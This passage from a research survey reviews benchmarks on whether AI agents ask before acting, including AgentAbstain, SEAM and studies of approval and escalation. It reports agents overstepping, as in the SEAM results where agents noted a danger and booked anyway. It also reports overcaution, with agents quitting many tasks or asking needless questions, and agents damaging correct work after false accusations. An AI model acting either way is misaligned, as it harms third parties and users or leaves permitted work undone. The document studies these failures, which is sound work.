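But unforeseen effects are probably more common in unfamiliar work. Suppose 50 of the plans involve systems the agent has never worked with, and these plans have four of the eight unforeseen effects. The risk from unforeseen effects alone is 8% for an unfamiliar plan and 0.4% for a familiar one. Asking about the unfamiliar plans loses 50 units. The reviewer may catch only half of the four effects, since the agent can't say what to look for, but stopping two saves 90 units. If the four effects were spread over 150 unfamiliar plans, asking would lose more than it saved, unless the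 possible harm were much greater than 50 units.

When a system is new to the agent, the agent should tell the reviewer so and ask what might depend on that system, rather than ask whether a particular effect is acceptable.

Recognising unfamiliar situations is difficult. Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied this problem widely for tasks like image classification but less for agents, where mistakes can be most dangerous. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) provide a benchmark for a realistic version of the problem in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. The agent has no contact with the expert during training and must then decide when to hand over control in changed surroundings.

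Agents built on language models can be told to stop when they lack information. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks whose instructions left out something important. One prompt allowed the agent to quit. Another required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or didn't know enough to judge them. On a scale from 0 to 3, allowing the agent to quit raised average safety by 0.17, while requiring it to quit under those conditions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

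The models responded very differently. With the strict prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. Helpfulness fell only slightly, which is encouraging, but most of the models had low helpfulness scores to begin with. The tasks were also designed to go wrong, and an agent that quit 72% of ordinary tasks would be of little use.

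When no mentor is available, the agent can leave unfamiliar cases alone. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, analyse an agent that either follows a standard policy or does nothing, and use the distance from familiar inputs to decide when acting would be too dangerous. This could suit a cloud agent at night if doing nothing is safe, which it may not be when a disk is filling up.

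An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar cases won't ask when a dangerous case looks ordinary. For example, the finance department may have just moved a report to a machine that used to be idle, and the similarity check will find plenty of precedents for stopping that machine. The company can still limit the damage by having the agent keep a stopped machine's disk for a month, which gives the finance department time to notice that the report is missing.

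## Do current AI agents ask when they should, and can they be trained to?

Agents built on language models usually decide for themselves when to ask, unless a fixed rule or an outside classifier decides for them. Such an agent may fail to notice a harmful side effect, notice it and go ahead without asking, or ask and then disobey the answer. These failures require different remedies, so it helps to know which are common.

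### Knowing when not to act

*AgentAbstain* tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail of the request, the data or the tools. The agent should do the first task but refuse or ask about the second, because the changed detail makes the work wrong, harmful or unjustified. For example, a user wants a briefing on a bill's approved 2024 draft, but in the second task a registry lists the 2025 draft as the approved one.

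An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that decides at random whether to act averages at most 25%.

The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Gemini did more of the tasks it should have done (90.5%, against 76.5% for Opus), but Opus held back on more of those it shouldn't have done (79.0%, against 65.4% for Gemini). On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should not have. Successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at declining those they shouldn't do.

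About half of the tasks change something, for example by sending an email, and the rest only require a report. An unsure agent should be more careful with tasks that change something, because a mistake there can do more harm. But the models held back correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of the read-only ones. The scoring was stricter for tasks that change something, since the agent had to withhold the action as well as say so. Even so, the final message amounted to a refusal about equally often, on 63.0% of the tasks that change something and 62.0% of the read-only ones.

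In some tasks, the warning sign, such as a disagreement between two records, appears only after the agent has started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent carried on after a tool had returned the warning sign. The agent had therefore retrieved the relevant information in most failures, but may not have recognized what it meant.

Some agents raise a problem only after they have acted. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents received requests that could match more than one record. In 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned the other match only afterwards.

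Only two of the eight kinds of warning sign in *AgentAbstain* are close to side effects: high-stakes actions and risks that emerge during the work. The others are missing details, ambiguous requests, conflicting constraints, missing tools, failing tools and conflicting evidence, so the overall score mostly measures how agents handle unclear or impossible requests. Average paired accuracy was 46% for the two kinds close to side effects, 61% for tool problems and 33% for conflicting constraints.

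*HERA* (Luo, Wen et al., 2026) tested newer models on 60 pairs of possible and impossible tasks. GPT-6 Astra stopped on 81.7% of the impossible tasks and got 70.0% of pairs right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 66.7% of pairs right, Kimi K3 48.3% and Claude Opus 5 38.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on both and got only 35.0% of pairs right on this test. That suggests the new test is harder and that GPT-6 Astra is a real improvement, although with only 60 pairs the margin of error is about 12 points. The test has little to do with side effects, since attempting an impossible task may only waste time.

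### Harm that no single page reveals

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests side effects more directly. In one task, a user tells the agent to deal with a colleague's email, which asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. According to her client record, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The request is clear and both pages are harmless on their own, but the booking could hurt someone who isn't part of the conversation. The nightly-report machine example has the same structure if one record lists the machine's jobs and another shows who needs the report.

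The benchmark has 600 such scenarios. Each also has a harmless version, in which the water is 32 °C, and a version in which the user adds one sentence stating the danger. Server logs record whether the agent made the harmful booking. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| Model and reasoning effort | Harmful bookings, danger only on the pages | Harmful bookings, danger stated by the user | Harmless version completed |
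|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, none | 91.6 | 10.9 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high | 47.3 | 1.6 | 95.3 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 37.8 | 3.4 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high | 17.5 | 1.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 3.6 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 0.2 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.4 |

The proprietary models rarely caused harm, but they completed fewer of the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, stopped without booking in 20.9% of them. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort had a harm rate of 0.2%, but this isn't good evidence of caution because the model mostly ran out of steps.

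#### Did the agents notice?

The general-purpose models that made many harmful bookings had nearly always opened the page that contained the decisive fact. To test whether they understood it, Zhou and colleagues showed models the pages from tasks they had done and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning switched on, the models said to stop in 90–97% of the harmful cases and only 9–15% of the harmless ones. Yet when they did the tasks themselves, they made 18–51% of the harmful bookings. They said to stop, when asked, in 81–89% of the cases where they had made the harmful booking.

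The models' written reasoning during the task helps to separate failing to notice from failing to ask. Without reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never mentioned the personal fact in 98.8% of its harmful runs, so it probably hadn't made the connection. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 wrote down the conflict in 81–87% of its harmful runs and confirmed the booking anyway. One agent wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then booked the scan. Reasoning therefore fixed much of the first problem and exposed the second. (What a model writes may not be what drives its decision, so this evidence isn't conclusive.)

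Where the warning appeared also made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning made 58.3% of the harmful bookings when the colleague's email stated the danger outright, but only 14.4% when the user quoted the same sentence in the instruction. The agents may treat text on a page as less binding than the user's instructions. The problem extends beyond safety to ordinary spending limits. In a related test, when a spending limit appeared only on a page, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash violated it in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with reasoning.

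A company could add a check just before the final click. Zhou and colleagues tested this by pausing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at that point and asking whether it should carry out the action. Harmful bookings fell by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. Its answer was to stop in 29–45% of harmful cases when the personal fact was in the record on the booking site, but in only 2–14% when it had read the fact earlier in an email. The check would probably work better if it showed the model the relevant records again.

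Agents also rarely looked for facts that the task didn't lead them to. When the warning about the person was in a separate email, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash opened it in 6% of runs with reasoning and in none without it. It stopped in eight of the nine runs where it opened the email. For such cases, the company needs to improve the agent's search before improving its rule for asking.

#### Earlier evidence of the same gap

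*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 328 risky situations from simulated tool use. The models recognised more than 98% of the risks when given a short abstract description of each, and 78.2% on average when given a full record of an agent's actions. When they had to continue the task themselves, they acted safely in at most 25.6% of cases.

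The study probably overstates the gap. Every situation was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have passed the first two tests. The third test also started from points where an earlier agent had gone on to do something risky. SEAM's newer results are more convincing because the models also had to recognise harmless cases.

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks and found a similar tendency, which it calls blind goal-directedness. On average, the models showed an intention to do something undesirable in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%. Weak models looked safer on the second measure because they often failed to finish. Llama 3.2 11B showed such an intention in 88.8% of tasks but carried it out in 17.7%.

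A third of the tasks involve something close to side effects. In one, the agent shares a meeting's agenda with colleagues and includes the user's private notes. Another third are ambiguous, and the rest are contradictory or impossible, such as making files confidential by giving everyone access to them. The researchers refined all the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary work.

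Agents can also harm a user's work when the user is mistaken. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), the user accuses the agent of an error in work that is correct. Agents damaged the work in up to 60.06% of runs, depending on the model. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and make the change. Stronger ones often found evidence that the work was right but still damaged it. One agent recognised that deleting a setting would disable a site's secure connection and found no replacement certificate, but deleted the setting anyway. It could easily have asked first: "This would take the secure site offline, shall I continue?"

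### Do agents obey the answer?

Disobedience seems much rarer, at least when the user's answer is explicit. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 100 situations each in a simulated online shop. They ran each situation once with the user's approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions. For any one model, 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

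The models completed 293 of the 300 approved actions. In most of the other seven cases, the agent asked again about something the user had already approved. One of these repeated questions was reasonable, because the agent had found a price difference the user might not have known about.

The surrounding software was less reliable than the models. One agent framework, CrewAI, failed to carry out half of the approved actions after a pause, although it had saved the approvals. In another, Agno, a user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the transfer still went ahead in all four tests. Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows built with the automation tool n8n. In 4 of the 59 they could compare, the action went ahead after the user pressed "Reject". Three of these never checked the user's answer, and the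 fourth recorded the rejected item as approved.

A company can fix these faults with ordinary programming and test the fixes. The approval records proposed in *Guarded Commits* would catch several of them. Vague consent is a harder problem. The rejections in this study specified exact actions, whereas most of the Anthropic classifier's failures on real cases came from interpreting an earlier approval too broadly.

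### Does fine-tuning teach a model to judge itself?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the decision to ask separately from the ability to spot harm. Eight models predicted decisions that people had already made, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. The prompt usually included an accuracy figure, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved.

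The researchers varied this figure to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. It ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if all of them were right. Even related models could differ greatly, with GPT-5-nano's threshold at 91%, 38 points above GPT-5-mini's.

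The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. Confidence and caution were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, overestimated its accuracy but still escalated most cases, so a company would have to measure both.

#### Telling the model the costs

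A prompt can state how bad a wrong answer is compared with escalating, so that the agent doesn't have to guess. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which means they should escalate when their chance of being right is below 75%. The table gives the percentage of decisions that followed this rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
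| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs only | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning only | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Both models did best when they were told the costs and used reasoning. Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen because it made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made Qwen escalate less. Even an agent that reasons well can't weigh a colleague's lost report against a minute of review time unless someone tells it what each is worth, so stating the costs seems an easy improvement. But with both numbers they needed in the prompt, Qwen still got a fifth of its decisions wrong and GPT-5-mini got an eighth wrong.

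#### A perfect score and its limits

Fine-tuning removed nearly all the remaining errors. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt and apply the cost rule step by step. With the standard wording, the trained model made the right choice in 100% of cases, including those about film preferences, which the fine-tuning examples did not include.

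When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the missing figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% overstates how well the model judges when to escalate. The test used cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, for which the best thresholds are 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. A model that always assumed an accuracy of 80% would act at the two lowest ratios and escalate at the rest, without distinguishing easy cases from hard ones. It would still be right most of the time when the ratio is extreme. At a ratio of 4, where the choice depends more on the case, the tested model was right only 48–68% of the time.

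So the model learned to apply a formula but didn't learn to judge its own reliability. At the cloud company's cost ratio of 50 to 1, an agent that assumed it was 80% accurate on every plan would ask about all of them and lose 1,200 units a week.

The formula is still useful if the company has good probabilities from its review log, but ordinary code could then make the comparison without fine-tuning. The hard part is estimating q, which the experiment didn't train the model to do. The experiment also involved no side effects, because the models only predicted past decisions.

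A simpler intervention may be enough when a model already judges an outcome unknowable. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) studies predictions of short-term prices, sports fixtures and rain. Models that judged an outcome unknowable still committed to an answer after seeing fabricated, uninformative evidence, but a single instruction made their actions match their judgment again. A one-sentence instruction helped less in SEAM. Telling DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting reduced harmful bookings from 50.0% to 28.3% with reasoning. That is still far above the 2.1% when the user stated the danger.

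### Training on what each choice would have led to

A review log doesn't show what the agent's other options would have led to, but in a simulator, researchers can try them all. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points. At each one, they made copies and forced the agent to take a different kind of step in each copy:

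- ask the user
- search for information
- make a change that someone can undo
- make a change that nobody can undo.

Not every step was possible at every point. After the forced step, the agent finished the task on its own. The researchers scored each of the 3,115 results for success, then subtracted a penalty for the interaction and another if the agent made an irreversible change without authorisation. They then trained a small separate model, the controller, to predict these results and rank the steps, leaving the main agent unchanged.

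When tested on types of task that were new to it, the controller raised the benchmark's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.022 to 0.058 for three sizes of agent. For two of the three sizes, the uncertainty across types of task was large enough that there may have been no gain.

When the controller could overrule the agent throughout a task, it did so at 93% of decision points and the score fell by 0.071. The researchers therefore made it hand back control after it chose the same kind of step three times in a row. It then intervened at 23% of decision points and the score rose by 0.034. One likely reason frequent intervention lowered the score is that the training data covered a single forced step followed by the agent's normal behaviour, whereas repeated interventions take the agent into situations the data doesn't describe.

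Unauthorised irreversible changes became more common with the improved controller in every evaluation that reported them, so Liu and colleagues describe their result as one about competence, not safety. Asking may not have helped more because one question didn't keep the agent safe for the rest of the task. Unauthorised irreversible changes occurred in 4.3% of the runs that began with a forced question and 3.7% of those that began with a forced irreversible step, though these runs didn't all start from the same points.

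In the paper's listed training settings, an unauthorised irreversible change and a failed task carry the same penalty. A cloud company that used those settings would be training its agent to treat losing a database as no worse than leaving a clean-up unfinished. The company could set a larger penalty for unauthorised irreversible changes, but the data has few examples of them. The labels are also noisy, since the best step changed at 345 of 725 decision points when the researchers repeated the labelling process.

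The method could still be useful for side effects. A company could copy a test version of its cloud system, let the agent shut down a machine in one copy and ask in another, and then check which reports went missing. But the simulator would have to include the reports and the people who need them, and someone would still have to decide which losses are objectionable.

### Changing the software around the model

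Companies that rent a model can still change its harness (the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it). Luo and colleagues had an automated system improve a harness for GPT-5.6 Luna over six rounds. After each round, the system created new tasks aimed at the agent's remaining weaknesses. With the final harness, the agent stopped on 83.3% of impossible tasks, up from 61.7%, and completed 76.7% of possible tasks, up from 68.3%. A plain instruction to abstain when appropriate raised the stopping rate only to 68.3% and lowered the completion rate to 63.3%.

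The changes included checks that the agent had enough evidence to continue, that different sources agreed, and that an important action met all its constraints at once. The same harness raised the rate of correct stopping by 15.3 points on average in 19 other models, without any tuning for them, but it roughly doubled the typical price of a run. The repeated rounds of new tasks may not have been necessary, since a version that built new tasks only from the original agent's failures got slightly more pairs right (73.3% vs. 70.0%).

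Another approach is to let a second copy of the model review each action. Tang and colleagues added such a verifier, along with a step that first rewrites the agent's record as a short general description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in 18.3% of risky situations with no safety prompt, 55.2% with one, and 79.6% with the verifier. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 4.9%, 16.5%, and 45.4%. The verifier relies on models being better at judging risks than at avoiding them.

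In SEAM, models judged well when they saw all the relevant pages together, and poorly when interrupted at the last click. This suggests that a verifier for the cloud agent should get the machine's job schedule and the list of people who use its reports, not just the shutdown command. But the SEAM researchers knew which few pages mattered, while a real verifier would have to find the relevant information among thousands of records.

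### How many needless questions are worthwhile?

An agent can score well on many safety tests by asking all the time. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, adding a policy of confirming actions first cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% in three models, but it also cut the share of tasks completed by 13–17 percentage points. For an agent that makes unauthorised changes in 15.2% of tasks, that would mean 8 to 11 fewer such changes and 13 to 17 more unfinished tasks per 100 tasks. The policy would be worthwhile if an unauthorised change were at least about twice as bad as an unfinished task. In practice, it might be worthwhile even if unauthorised changes were less bad than that, because the benchmark doesn't simulate a full conversation after a question, and a real user could answer and let the agent finish.

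Most of the benefit should come from ambiguous requests. Agents made unauthorised changes in 38.8% of the benchmark's ambiguous tasks and 8.4% of the others, even though their instructions told them to ask when a request was ambiguous. The 8.4% figure is the better guide to side effects because it includes cases where agents commented on an internal ticket when the user had only wanted a reply to a customer. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* also found that some agents asked unnecessary questions, meaning ones the evidence already answered, and still acted too soon in other cases.

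The cloud example roughly illustrates the trade-off between the models in SEAM. Suppose two agents each handle the example's 1,000 weekly plans, one with Claude Opus 5.5's rates in SEAM and the other with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017's. Suppose also that whenever an agent stops, it asks a reviewer who never errs.

| Rates taken from | Needless questions | Useful questions | Objectionable effects missed | Weekly loss |
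|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 201 | 40 | 0 | 441 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high | 67 | 33 | 7 | 615 |

The more cautious agent is better for this company, even though it asks three times as many needless questions. The other agent is better if an objectionable effect counts as a loss of less than about 25 units, or if the longer list of questions makes the reviewer careless. For example, if the reviewer catches every objectionable effect in a list of 100 questions but misses 10% of them in a list of 241, the more cautious agent's loss rises to 621 units, slightly more than the other agent's.
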